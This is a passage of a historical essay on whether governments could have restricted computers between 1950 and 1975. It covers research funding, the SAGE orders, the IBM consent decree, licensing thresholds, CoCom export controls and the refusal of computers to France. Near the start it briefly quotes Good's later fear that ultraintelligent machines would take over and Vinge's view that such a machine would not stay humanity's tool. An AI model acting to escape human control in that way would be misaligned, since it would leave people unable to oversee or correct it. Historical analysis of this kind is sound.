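In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected the machines to make rapid progress in medicine and other sciences. They would also need to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with problems they had caused. People would live longer and overpopulate the world, and cheap robots would take their jobs. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

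If Good was right, each year of restraint on computers in the 1960s would have done harm that supporters of restraint did not count, by delaying the machine that was supposed to save everyone. But his conclusion depends partly on the claim that humanity could not survive for long without the machine. The Cold War ended without one, which is evidence against this claim, although people may simply have been lucky.

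The second claim is that people could control the machine. Good stated this as a condition and did not try to prove it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied that a machine like Good's would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

Good came to share these doubts. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, and Barrat later found it among Good's papers. In it Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

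### Rivals who will not stop

Many people have used competition as an argument against restraint. If one country or company stops, its rivals continue, so the technology arrives anyway and the one that stopped loses its influence over how it develops. The rivals may also be less careful. An agreement to stop together would avoid this, but each side would need a way to check that the others were complying. Wiener expressed the same worry about companies in his 1949 letter to Walter Reuther.

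Good was more hopeful in 1962. He wanted there to be eventually only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations. He suggested that if the United States and the Soviet Union each built one first, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

The competition argument assumes that rivals can continue without the leader and that they want to, and each claim needs its own evidence. A rival that is years behind may depend on copying the leader's designs or buying its parts, in which case the leader slows both of them by slowing down. A rival may also be building something mainly because the leader has it. The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind, can continue alone and would want the technology whatever the leader did.

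The danger of falling behind also depends on what the rivals are competing over. A Soviet lead in missile guidance would have endangered the United States. Falling behind in payroll processing could have lost American companies sales to foreign competitors with lower office costs, but it would not have endangered the country.

Maas uses history to answer the argument from competition. Governments have often given up weapons and other technologies that looked valuable, including radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they forget the weapons that nobody built. He admits that in some cases governments stopped because the technology seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Those cases show that a race is not inevitable, but they are weak evidence about whether a government would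 give up something that works.

Maas also lists conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own. They include a long and uncertain path to a working product, with nothing profitable along the way, and a single institution that controls the work. Computers met few of these conditions. In 1950 the armed forces paid for most of the work in the United States, which gave the government unusual control. But even an unfinished computer could be useful, as Argonne's AVIDAC was in 1953. By the late 1950s companies were making money from each new model, and no single institution could decide to stop.

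### Collingridge's dilemma in 1950 and 1970

In his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to find a good time to restrict a technology. When a technology is new, few people own it and changing it is cheap, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify a restriction. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive because companies have invested in it, workers have trained for it, and engineers have designed other things around it. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

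Von Neumann had described the first half of Collingridge's dilemma when he warned about early guesses, and Butler's professor had seen the second half in the population that could no longer live without steam. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and designs that they could correct cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

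In the spring of 1950, SEAC was the only computer in regular operation in the United States, and the government could have stopped most other computer projects by cutting their budgets. But a president would have had little information about what harm computers would do. Wiener had warned of unemployment, but hardly anyone was worried about pooled files on private citizens, which people were arguing about by the late 1960s.

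Collingridge's dilemma fits military computing less well. People already knew in 1950 that computers helped to design weapons, because that was one of the main reasons for building them. The government had the information and the power to stop this work, but it wanted the weapons. The dilemma explains why people who want to control a technology may fail, so it does not apply when those in charge do not want to control it.

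By 1970 people could see that two decades of computers had not produced the mass unemployment Wiener feared, and the danger to privacy was clearer. But banks, airlines and the tax authorities had come to rely on computers. A bank forced to give them up would have needed to hire and train clerks to process checks by hand, and in the meantime its customers would have waited for their money.

The number of general-purpose computers in the United States probably rose by more than half in 1962, while experts still disagreed about whether automation caused unemployment. Anyone who waited for them to agree before restricting computers would have faced a far larger industry.

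The dilemma depends on the claim that people learn of a technology's harms only after they have come to rely on it. That is roughly what happened with computers as a whole, but it was less true of particular uses. In 1970 a legislature could still have forbidden an agency to combine its tax and medical files, with little effect on anyone who used a computer for payroll, but it could not have removed computers from banking without disrupting the whole country's payments.

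## Could the United States have held computers back at home?

In 1950 a president could have stopped most computer projects by cutting their budgets, but by 1970 he would have needed an act of Congress and a body of inspectors. In those twenty years the government could have restricted computers through its research money, its military orders, the few companies that sold most of the machines, those companies' patents, or the parts inside the machines. Some of these methods would have slowed computers a good deal, at least until foreign producers filled the gap, but nearly all would have worked best before 1960.

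### Federal research money

The government funded roughly three-quarters of the computer field before 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. By 1950 it was spending only $15 million to $20 million a year on computers, far less than it spent on aircraft or missiles.

Private investors would not have replaced this money quickly. *Military Roots* says military officials first tried to persuade established companies and investment bankers that computers were a business opportunity, and failed. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the ENIAC project, started a company in 1946 to sell computers commercially, and it went on to design the UNIVAC. The company built a small machine for an aircraft maker for a fixed fee of $100,000, but spent $278,000 on it. In 1948 it failed a security clearance and lost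 several important government contracts before officials cleared it. By early 1950 it was so short of cash that one more canceled order might have put it out of business, and Eckert and Mauchly sold it to Remington Rand, an office-machine company.

But nobody in Washington controlled all the money for computers. During the war, the government's science agency fiercely opposed ENIAC, and the Army paid for it anyway. The Bureau of Standards built its second computer with leftover funds.

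The clearest case is Whirlwind, a computer that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Its costs kept rising. For fiscal 1949 MIT asked for almost $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the Navy research office's mathematics budget. The Navy gave it $1.2 million that year and $750,000 the next, and in 1950 a review panel concluded that the machine had no suitable mission. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the Air Force wanted a computer that could help it find bombers. The Air Force paid about two-thirds of Whirlwind's costs in fiscal 1951 and eventually spent $13.8 million on it, almost four times as much as the Navy.

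So a cut by one agency could fail because another agency wanted the same machine. A president could have ordered all of them to stop. In 1950, that would probably have delayed commercial computers by several years, but it would not have prevented them. IBM started an experimental computer at the end of 1949, and between 1949 and 1952 it installed about 250 sets of equipment that joined an electronic calculator to an accounting machine. Its engineers were already working toward a computer, though its managers were in no hurry.

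### Military orders and SAGE

The government was also the main customer. About eighty organizations built computers in the United States during the 1950s, and the armed forces or defense contractors paid for the first machine that most of them built.

The largest order was for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defense system that grew out of Whirlwind. Radars and other sources sent reports to 23 direction centers, where computers displayed aircraft positions on screens so operators could identify and track them. Each center had two computers, one working and one on standby. Each computer weighed 300 tons, according to History of Computer Communications, a website on the early industry. The first center opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, and the National Research Council puts the total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion.

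IBM built 56 of the SAGE computers and earned more than $500 million from them, or about $9 million each. By comparison, all nineteen of its 701 computers brought in about $4.6 million a year in rent. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE*, a catalog entry, gives a figure of over $1 billion for the whole life of the system. IBM attributes 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 to SAGE. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran the company for much of this period, later wrote that he had worked harder for the production contract than for any other sale in his life. He agreed on a handshake to build a factory for it.

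If the Air Force had not ordered SAGE, IBM would have had to find another way to pay for learning to mass-produce computers. The industry would also have had fewer programmers, because the nonprofit that wrote the SAGE software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. American Airlines' reservation system, one of the first large commercial networks, also drew on SAGE technology.

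The country could arguably even have done without SAGE. It was out of date by the time it was complete, because long-range missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. But this became clear only in 1957, two years after IBM finished the prototype. Canceling the system then would have saved a great deal of money and done little to slow commercial computing. To hold computers back, the Air Force would have had to refuse SAGE around 1951, during the Korean War, when a Soviet bomber attack looked like a real possibility.

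Restricting computers in the 1950s would have been difficult mainly because the government, which had the strongest means of slowing their development, was also the customer that most wanted them. Any official who proposed withholding funding would have been asking the armed forces to do without computers.

The government might have kept computers for itself and denied them to business. *Computing the American Way* (Haigh, 2009) recounts a similar step during the Second World War, when the government banned the production of civilian cars and Ford's factories made tanks and jeeps instead. A ban on civilian computers would have been less disruptive in 1951, since almost no business had one. *The Entrance of IBM* (History of Computer Communications) cites a magazine's recollection that people in 1950 expected eight or ten computers to satisfy everyone, so a legal limit of fifty might have passed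 with little protest.

A ban on office computers would have become harder to maintain over time. As long as the armed forces kept buying computers, the machines would have become cheaper and more reliable, and the people who had learned to program them would have looked for other work. The ban would have cost businesses more each year. Congress accepted the wartime ban on cars because everyone expected the war to end, but there would have been no similar reason to expect an end to the computer ban.

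Military orders mattered less after 1960. According to the National Research Council, the commercial computer industry became able to support itself without government funding and purchases in the early 1960s. The government still had some influence, because federal contracts paid for about 35 percent of IBM's research and development in 1963, down from more than half in the 1950s.

### IBM and its rivals

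If the government could not have cut off the industry's resources, it might still have regulated the companies. IBM had about 90 percent of the market for office machines in 1950, and Haigh reports that by the mid-1950s it had most of the American computer market as well. In the 1960s people joked that the industry consisted of IBM and the Seven Dwarves: Burroughs, Sperry Rand (the successor to Remington Rand), Honeywell, NCR, General Electric, RCA and Control Data. A production limit on these eight companies would have covered most of the computers Americans bought.

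If Congress had restricted only the eight big companies, the law would have missed others that could build computers. In 1950, when the aircraft company Northrop declined to set up a computer division, a large group of its engineers left and started their own firm. Northrop later sold its remaining computer business to Bendix, which introduced a small computer in 1956 for $45,000 and sold more than 300. Firms like Bendix would have taken some of the eight companies' customers, so a law would have had to license every manufacturer. There were only about eighty, few enough for a federal agency to watch, which made factories a far better place to control computers than the offices that used them.

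IBM's practice of renting out its machines would also have helped. Because it rented them, IBM knew where each one was, billed the user every month and could take the machine back. An agency that wanted a register of computers could have started with IBM's accounts.

### The 1956 antitrust decrees

Instead the government dismantled this arrangement. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1952 for monopolizing the tabulating industry, and on January 25, 1956 the two sides agreed to a court order called a consent decree. The New York federal court's decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) covered computers as well as punched-card machines.

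The decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale, on terms about as good as its rental terms. IBM had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repairers and, for a time, train the repairers. When it took back a used machine under the decree, it had to invite second-hand dealers to buy it. It could no longer require customers to say what a standard machine was for. It also had to license its computer patents, including any it acquired in the next five years, to anyone who would pay a reasonable royalty.

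These terms were meant to make IBM's customers freer and its rivals stronger, and they did. They also made computers harder to restrict. Once a company could buy a machine outright, have someone else repair it and sell it to a dealer, IBM could no longer tell from its accounts where all the machines were. The ban on asking about use ruled out the simplest way to check what people did with them.

The decree also shows how much control the government could exert over the leading manufacturer. It even limited the terms on which IBM could hire an outside inventor. Forty years after the court approved the decree, a notice in the Federal Register (1996) invited comments on a proposal to end it. A government that could impose such terms to spread computers had the legal and administrative skill to impose others to hold them back, although it would have needed a new law, since antitrust law exists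 to increase competition.

A second consent decree in 1956 dealt with AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system and owned Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented. The decree let AT&T keep its telephone business whole in return for licensing all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated how much the decree increased later invention. They counted how often new patents cited Bell's old ones over the next five years, since inventors normally cite the earlier patents they build on. Because citations might have risen anyway, the journal version compares Bell's patents with patents from other owners that match them exactly on chosen characteristics. If citations to the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, any extra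 rise for Bell's patents is the effect of the decree.

Watzinger and colleagues found that free licensing raised follow-on invention, measured by patent citations, by 17 percent, mainly because young and small companies made more use of Bell's patents. The gains came outside telecommunications, which AT&T still monopolized. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention because some important inventions are never patented and some patents are worthless. The estimate also covers all of Bell's patents, not just those useful for computers.

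The result suggests that patents had only a limited effect as a means of restraint. If making them free added 17 percent, ordinary royalties had been holding back only a modest share of invention. A flat refusal to license would have held back more, which the study did not measure, but inventors can often find a way around a patent.

Patents gave no one lasting control over the most important ideas in computing. In 1945 John von Neumann's draft report on EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, described the stored-program design that most later computers followed. Copies circulated widely, and the Army's lawyers ruled that the ideas belonged to the public because too much time had passed since publication. Eckert and Mauchly had also filed for patents on ENIAC, but a court invalidated these in 1973. The big companies also fought each other over patents. Sperry Rand sued IBM in December 1955,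 and Computers and Automation printed the court papers, including IBM's counterclaim.

The government could have kept the design secret if it had acted in 1945. The Navy kept its code-breaking machines secret, and the Army could have classified the EDVAC report too. By the end of the summer of 1946 it was too late, because engineers from the University of Pennsylvania had taught a six-week course on computer design. The people it influenced included Maurice Wilkes, who went home to England and built a computer on the EDVAC plan.

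### Tubes, transistors and magnetic cores

Controlling parts works best when a part has few other uses. Vacuum tubes would have been a poor choice, because radios depended on them. In 1947 a British engineer made a computer memory from an ordinary cathode ray tube, the kind used as a television screen. Rationing these parts would have affected every household that wanted a radio or a television.

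Withholding defense money from transistor research would not have worked much better. The Defense Department paid for about 25 percent of Bell Laboratories' transistor research in the 1950s. Without that money, AT&T would still have had good reason to continue, because it wanted better switches for its telephone network. Losing the funding would have somewhat slowed the development of transistors, and so delayed the cheaper computers of the late 1950s.

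Magnetic cores, tiny rings of magnetic material that each stored one binary digit, would have been the best part to control. Jay Forrester's group at MIT developed them for the Whirlwind computer. Within five years they had displaced other kinds of fast memory, and they remained the standard until the early 1970s. Few people outside computing needed them. MIT licensed them to computer makers and specialist suppliers and collected royalties, so it had a list of most of the companies that mattered. The armed forces had paid for the development work and might have insisted on fewer licenses.

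MIT instead licensed core memory broadly and earned $25 million from it. If MIT had refused, the effect would have been smaller than core memory's success suggests, because researchers at Harvard and RCA were working on the same idea in 1949. Manufacturers could also have used magnetic drums, which were slower but good enough for the IBM 650, the best-selling computer of the mid-1950s. Payroll would still have been computerized, but airline reservations, which needed answers in seconds, might have had to wait.

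### Licensing machines above a fixed power

Licensing owners would have avoided many of these problems, because it would not have mattered who made the machine. *The Triple Revolution* proposed licensing without saying what would need a license. The simplest rule would have been a fixed limit on computing power. Lawyers could have written one, since the IBM decree's alternative tests for an electronic data processing system include the ability to store 1,000 characters.

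Suppose Congress had set the limit at the computing power that $1 million bought. At first only large organizations would have needed a license. But the same computing power gets cheaper every year. If its price falls by 25 percent a year, it costs about $56,000 after ten years and $3,200 after twenty.

The real fall was faster. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to modern computers, and estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation after inflation. It fell by about 35 percent a year from 1955 to 1965, 30 percent from 1965 to 1975, and 19 percent from 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus reports these as logarithmic rates of 42.5, 36.3, and 21.6 percent.

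On these figures, computing power that cost $1 million in 1955 would have cost about $14,000 in 1965 ($1,000,000 × e^−4.25) and about $380 in 1975.

The number of owners depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. A cautious assumption is that total spending on machines of this power stays the same, so if the price halves, twice as many people own one. The table starts with 100 owners. It includes a slow case in which prices fall 15 percent a year, because Nordhaus reports that the earliest studies of computer prices found declines of 15 to 30 percent.

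| Fall in price | Price after 10 years | Owners after 10 years | Price after 20 years | Owners after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | $197,000 | 510 | $39,000 | 2,600 |
| 25% a year | $56,000 | 1,800 | $3,200 | 32,000 |
| Nordhaus's rates, starting in 1955 | $14,000 | 7,000 | $380 | 260,000 |
| Nordhaus's rates, starting in 1964 | $25,000 | 4,000 | $2,500 | 40,000 |

The later start gives a slower spread because it includes more of the 1970s, when Nordhaus found the least progress. He could not explain that slowdown, and his other estimates are also rough. An error of ten points in his yearly rate for 1955 to 1965, well within the uncertainty of his method, would change the price after ten years by a factor of 2.7.

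The table may exaggerate the problem. Nordhaus measured the price of calculation, but an office also needed printers and tape drives, whose prices probably fell more slowly. Licensing would also have slowed the fall in prices, because lower sales would have left less money for research. But total spending on computers rose quickly in these years, so assuming constant spending understates the number of owners.

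Inspection would have become too expensive relative to the price of the machines, a more serious problem than the number of owners. If a visit cost $100, that would be less than 1 percent of the price of a $14,000 machine but more than a quarter of the price of a $380 one. The number of owners alone would not have defeated the scheme. If each inspector could visit 100 sites a year, 70 inspectors could cover 7,000 owners, and 2,600 could cover 260,000.

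Small machines are also easy to hide. ENIAC took up 1,800 square feet and used 174 kilowatts of electricity, so an inspector could have found a machine like it from the power bill. The first microprocessor put a computer's central processor on a single chip in 1971, and computers eventually became small enough to fit in a drawer.

Officials could have kept the number of licenses down if they had raised the limit above which a computer needed one every few years. That would have kept the largest computers under control, but the office machines that worried clerks and their unions would have stopped needing licenses almost at once. Waiting for prices to settle would not have helped either. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly and that the decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s.

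A determined government could therefore have controlled computers domestically for about fifteen years if it had started in the mid-1950s. It would have needed to license manufacturers as well as owners, and to leave IBM's rental system alone. I estimate that practical control would have ended in 1970, give or take five years.

By then, computing power that had cost $1 million in 1955 cost about $2,300, according to Nordhaus's figures. The country had tens of thousands of computers, and users owned many of them outright. By 1976, when the Apple I appeared, hobbyists were buying computers for their homes, and no inspectorate could have kept up with them.

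## Other countries' computers, and attempts to deny them

An American licensing law would not have applied in Britain, France or the Soviet Union. How much an American halt would have slowed other countries depends on when it came, because several were close behind the United States in 1950 but far behind by the mid-1960s. The best evidence comes from the decades when the United States tried to deny foreign countries its most powerful computers.

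### Computing outside the United States

In 1950 Britain was arguably ahead. EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes built at Cambridge on the EDVAC plan, began running in 1949, a year before SEAC. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) ranks Britain a strong second to the United States by the early 1950s. By then West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had also built working electronic computers without having to wait for American machines. German engineers, like the Americans, had begun during the war.

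Over the next several years a dozen more countries built computers, but the American lead grew quickly. French production was tiny. The company SEA made only two of its large Dorothée computers between 1957 and 1962, both for military establishments (Mounier-Kuhn, *Les supercalculateurs*, 2013). The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) sent a team to England for training in 1956 and bought its first digital computers a year later. It kept buying the most powerful machines it could get, nearly all American, and for many years was IBM's largest customer outside the United States (Amouyal, *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, 1990).

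Goodman considers the American lead "overwhelming" by the mid-1960s. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan let American companies take large shares of their markets, and the strengths of their own manufacturers often came from American technology or from competing with it. Many foreign designs followed IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Programs written for a small System/360 also ran on the larger ones, so customers could move to a bigger machine without rewriting their programs. A manufacturer that copied the design could win over IBM's customers because their programs would run on its machines too. Goodman thinks Japanese companies did this most successfully.

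### How the Soviet Union fell behind

After the war, Soviet officials tried to buy ENIAC's documentation and then ENIAC itself. By 1950 Soviet engineers had built a punched-card calculator based on an IBM model. In 1951 they finished MESM, the first stored-program computer in continental Europe.

Soviet newspapers were attacking American computers at the time. In January 1950 Time put a Harvard computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. That May Boris Agapov, science editor of the Literary Gazette, published a scornful reply, which the historian Slava Gerovitch describes in his Nautilus magazine essay *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). The Soviet press later attacked Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Meanwhile two secret state programs were building large computers for military calculations. One produced seven copies of a machine called Strela,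 which the armed forces used to help design the hydrogen bomb and plan missile defense.

Official hostility did not stop the military machines, and computer specialists handled the contradiction by paying lip service to the campaign. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, some published articles that denounced Wiener's ideas while praising their own research, which used the same ideas. Goodman calls the belief that Stalin's government suppressed computing "something of a myth", though the government did strongly oppose mathematical methods in economic planning. After Stalin's death in 1953 cybernetics became fashionable, and academics planned to run much of the economy with computers. The officials who controlled investment mostly ignored them, and the new enthusiasm led to few civilian computers.

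The Soviet Union fell further behind with each generation of machines. The dates in this table come from Goodman.

| Type of computer | American example | Soviet example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program | SEAC, 1950 | MESM, 1951 | 1 year |
| Transistor | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | 6 years |
| Compatible family for office work | System/360, 1965 | Ryad, 1973 | 8 years |

Everyday use of computers depended more on how many a country had than on when it first built them. IBM built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970. The Soviet Union's own attempt at a family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, went into production at about the same time as the System/360 and probably never reached 1,000 machines.

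The failure of the Ural computers helped persuade planners to copy IBM. They wanted computers that could keep records at every level of the economy, from a small railroad yard to a ministry. In 1966 the institute leading the project reported favorably on the System/360, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. East Germany, which was already copying the design, also argued for it, while others wanted an original design out of national pride. IBM's design won largely because so many programs already existed for it. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing them.

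The result was called Ryad. Its engineers made their own circuits but used IBM's instructions and data formats, so IBM's programs would run with little change. The factory in Minsk took its first small batch back for redesign within two months. In May 1973 officials exhibited six of the seven models in Moscow and said three were in production. Goodman judges that the Soviet Union and its allies took as long to copy the System/360 as IBM had taken to create it. By the time they had several thousand Ryads running, they were copying IBM's next family.

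### What the Western embargo added

The Soviet Union was under a Western embargo throughout this period. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom was informal, as the congressional Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, so each government enforced its own rules.

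CoCom restricted the newest computers and allowed exports of older ones. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a 1988 memo that controls on a particular computer technology lasted about five years on average. He had argued in *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985) that nobody could keep such secrets indefinitely and that "only delay is feasible".

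Much Western computer technology reached the Soviet bloc legally. Britain sold the Soviet Union an Elliott 802 in 1959, and several Soviet allies later bought small and medium System/360s, which came with software and membership in IBM's main users' group. Soviet engineers could read Western journals, meet Western specialists at conferences and hire them as consultants. Goodman saw no effective way to deny them IBM's software, because thousands of offices around the world had it. He thought a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

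Smugglers supplied some of the rest. Soviet buyers obtained whole IBM systems, often through Western businessmen who set up dummy companies to buy them. Penalties could be mild. The president of one company that faced 55 counts of breaking the rules paid a $10,000 fine and lost his export rights for five years, according to Lotysz's *Circumventing restrictions*. Soviet papers that reached the West suggest how large the effort became. Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet program met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries for hardware and documents, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*. About 70 percent of the items it acquired in the West were under export control. These figures cover all kinds of technology, not just computers, and a count of successes doesn't show how much the embargo kept out.

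Estimates of the total Soviet lag in computing are easier to find than estimates of how much of it CoCom caused. When Washington blocked a $13 million computer sale, Western experts consulted by *Time* put the lag at three to ten years. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history thesis, argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy. Goodman puts most of the blame on Soviet decisions. The armed forces could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if they had pushed for them, but they had other priorities. The country had no office-machine industry to build on, and the government stopped most of its specialists from traveling abroad.

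Goodman's explanation fits what happened once Soviet factories could make Ryads in quantity. Users struggled to keep them running, and a repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad for about three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen, partly because the room had no air conditioning and the computer overheated. More imports would not have solved these problems. CoCom therefore probably accounts for at most a few years of the gap in ordinary computers.

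The embargo mattered more for the most powerful machines. Until 1973 the best computer in Soviet serial production was the BESM-6, which was much weaker than the Control Data 6600, an American machine from 1964. In 1990 the United States let Control Data sell the Soviet Union six mainframes for work on nuclear reactor safety. They were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). The Soviet Union would have had less reason to spend $32 million on them if the embargo had pushed its own industry to catch up.

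An embargo can also encourage the target country to make its own computers. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom led the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse engineering. But Soviet leaders had wanted an independent computer industry from the start, for military reasons, and would probably have built one anyway. So the embargo delayed Soviet computing more than it encouraged domestic production.

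### The refusal to France

France was an American ally, but President Charles de Gaulle was building nuclear forces outside NATO's control. On April 20, 1964, the White House told government departments not to help him. *National Security Action Memorandum, NSAM 294* (Bundy, 1964) also asked for technical guidelines to stop French weapons designers from getting American aid.

Late that year two sales of computers to France were waiting for approval. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether refusing the sales would hold back the French weapons program enough to justify interfering with trade. He also worried that selling the machines would make the United States look like a partner in the program. In the same letter he urged approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium, since the uranium would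 make little difference to the program and the United States had promised it in 1959.

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted a Control Data 6600, but American officials feared it would help France design a hydrogen bomb. Washington refused to license the large computers. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, while NCAER's *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* gives 1964 and other accounts give 1966.

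French bomb designers already had a powerful American computer, an IBM Stretch. Pierre Billaud directed their research center at Limeil, near Paris, until 1966. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), he blames the hydrogen bomb's delay on two problems other than computing. The defense ministry refused to pay for hydrogen-bomb research, and nobody at Limeil knew how to compress the fuel before it heated up. In June 1965 one of Billaud's department heads demanded all the center's computing time for a new program, which suggests that computing time was scarce. Billaud refused because he thought the team lacked an idea that better software would not supply.

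In April 1967, after a colleague noticed a strange result in a computer calculation, the physicist Michel Carayol realized that X-rays from a small atomic explosion could compress the fuel. France tested its first hydrogen bomb on August 24, 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. China, which also faced a Western embargo, had needed less than three years. Billaud lost his post during the delay and had reason to blame the government, but a shortage of computers would have been an even better excuse. The refusal therefore probably delayed the French bomb very little.

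The refusal didn't last long for civilian research either. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civilian side could buy large computers and its weapons division could not. The civilian side got a 6600 in October 1967 and one of IBM's largest machines the next year. That was about two and a half years after the refusal. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

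By then the French government had launched Plan Calcul, a national program for the computer industry that it expected to cost more than a billion francs. In late 1966 it merged two French companies, CAE and SEA, into a new manufacturer called CII. The American refusal was only one reason for the plan. Two years earlier General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's main computer company, and the government feared depending on foreign suppliers.

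Plan Calcul did not replace the computer that Washington had withheld. CII concentrated on medium-sized machines for offices, and Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a very large computer as "very vague". CII's 10070 model was of American origin, according to PATSTEC, a French program that preserves scientific equipment. The government had hoped to create a normal commercial industry but ended up as the program's funder, entrepreneur and customer, as Kuo (2022) shows in *Plan Calcul*.

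The ban on computers for weapons design lasted much longer on paper. According to Henry Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the White House decided in 1971 that it needed special assurances from France only for computers that could move more than 200 million bits per second. In 1975 Control Data applied to sell the weapons division a newer computer, the 7600. IBM protested, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, suggested approving a single computer and letting the French choose who made it. By this time the United States was secretly helping France with its missiles.

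The American refusal did more to encourage a French computer industry than to delay French research. It set civilian researchers back a couple of years and probably delayed the bomb designers less. It also gave supporters of a national industry a strong argument, and the government funded that industry for years. The industry was weak, though, so the United States lost some goodwill and a few sales but did not gain a serious competitor.

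### What American restraint alone would have bought

In both cases, the United States withheld computers from other countries while it went on building them. If it had stopped building them, other countries would have lost a supplier and a source of designs to copy.

An American halt in 1950 would have left Britain in the lead, with a working computer and a published design. British engineers would have continued, but without the American military orders that paid for magnetic-core memory and mass production. Progress would probably have slowed everywhere for some years. The American government would have had less influence over the technology and no obvious way to stop the British.

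A halt in 1964, just before IBM introduced the System/360, would have done more to hurt countries that copied American designs. Neither Soviet planners nor Japanese companies would have had a System/360 to copy. But by then office managers in many countries wanted computers, and engineers in many countries could build them. IBM also had factories abroad, so a law that applied only within the United States would have moved some production to Europe.

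The Soviet Union took about eight years to match IBM's System/360, even by copying it. British and Japanese companies were more capable and, after an American halt, could have sold to IBM's former customers. A halt in the mid-1960s might therefore have delayed the most advanced computers by about five years worldwide, and cheaper office machines by less. This is a rough guess, since no country that led in computing ever stopped.

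### Checking a joint limit

American officials worried most about the Soviet Union, so they would hardly have accepted a limit that did not bind it. Each side would have needed to know what the other was building. Outsiders knew very little about Soviet computing, even when the government had no strong reason to hide it. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official had leaked the decision to copy IBM about ten years earlier. The official Soviet history dated the decision to December 1969. Analysts could not date this major industrial decision to within five years, even though the resulting machines were on public display.

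Military computers were far harder to track. Goodman notes that Ryad used only a fraction of the Soviet Union's known capacity for making computers, and that much of the rest was secret. Computers sit in ordinary buildings and can't be spotted from the air as missile silos can, so inspectors would have needed to enter factories, count the computers they shipped and then visit the buyers, including weapons laboratories. The Soviet government hid some of its computer work even from its East European allies, so it would have been very reluctant to let Americans in.

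The two governments would also have needed to agree on a definition of a restricted computer, perhaps one based on speed like the American rule of 1971, and on every revision of it. Other countries would have had to join, because a limit that left out the Soviet Union's allies, or Britain and Japan, would have moved production to them. Ryad involved 70 to 80 research and production organizations in several countries, and East Germany and Hungary exported about a third of their Ryads to the Soviet Union.

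The strictness of inspections would have depended on the purpose of the limit. To slow the spread of office computers, each side would have needed to count thousands of machines and could have tolerated missing a few hundred. Each side would have needed to find every large computer to slow weapons design, because the Soviet armed forces had only seven Strelas and the French designed their hydrogen bomb with one Stretch.

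## Places and trades that did restrict computers

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to limit computers, but some smaller restrictions did take effect. Printers in New York kept computers out of newspaper composing rooms for years. Insurance workers in India resisted computers, Brazil shut out foreign microcomputers, and Sweden required permits for computer files about people. American politicians stopped a planned federal data center. These groups wanted to protect jobs, domestic manufacturers or privacy, not to end computing, so it is fair to judge each restriction by whether it served its aim and what harm it did.

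### New York's newspaper printers

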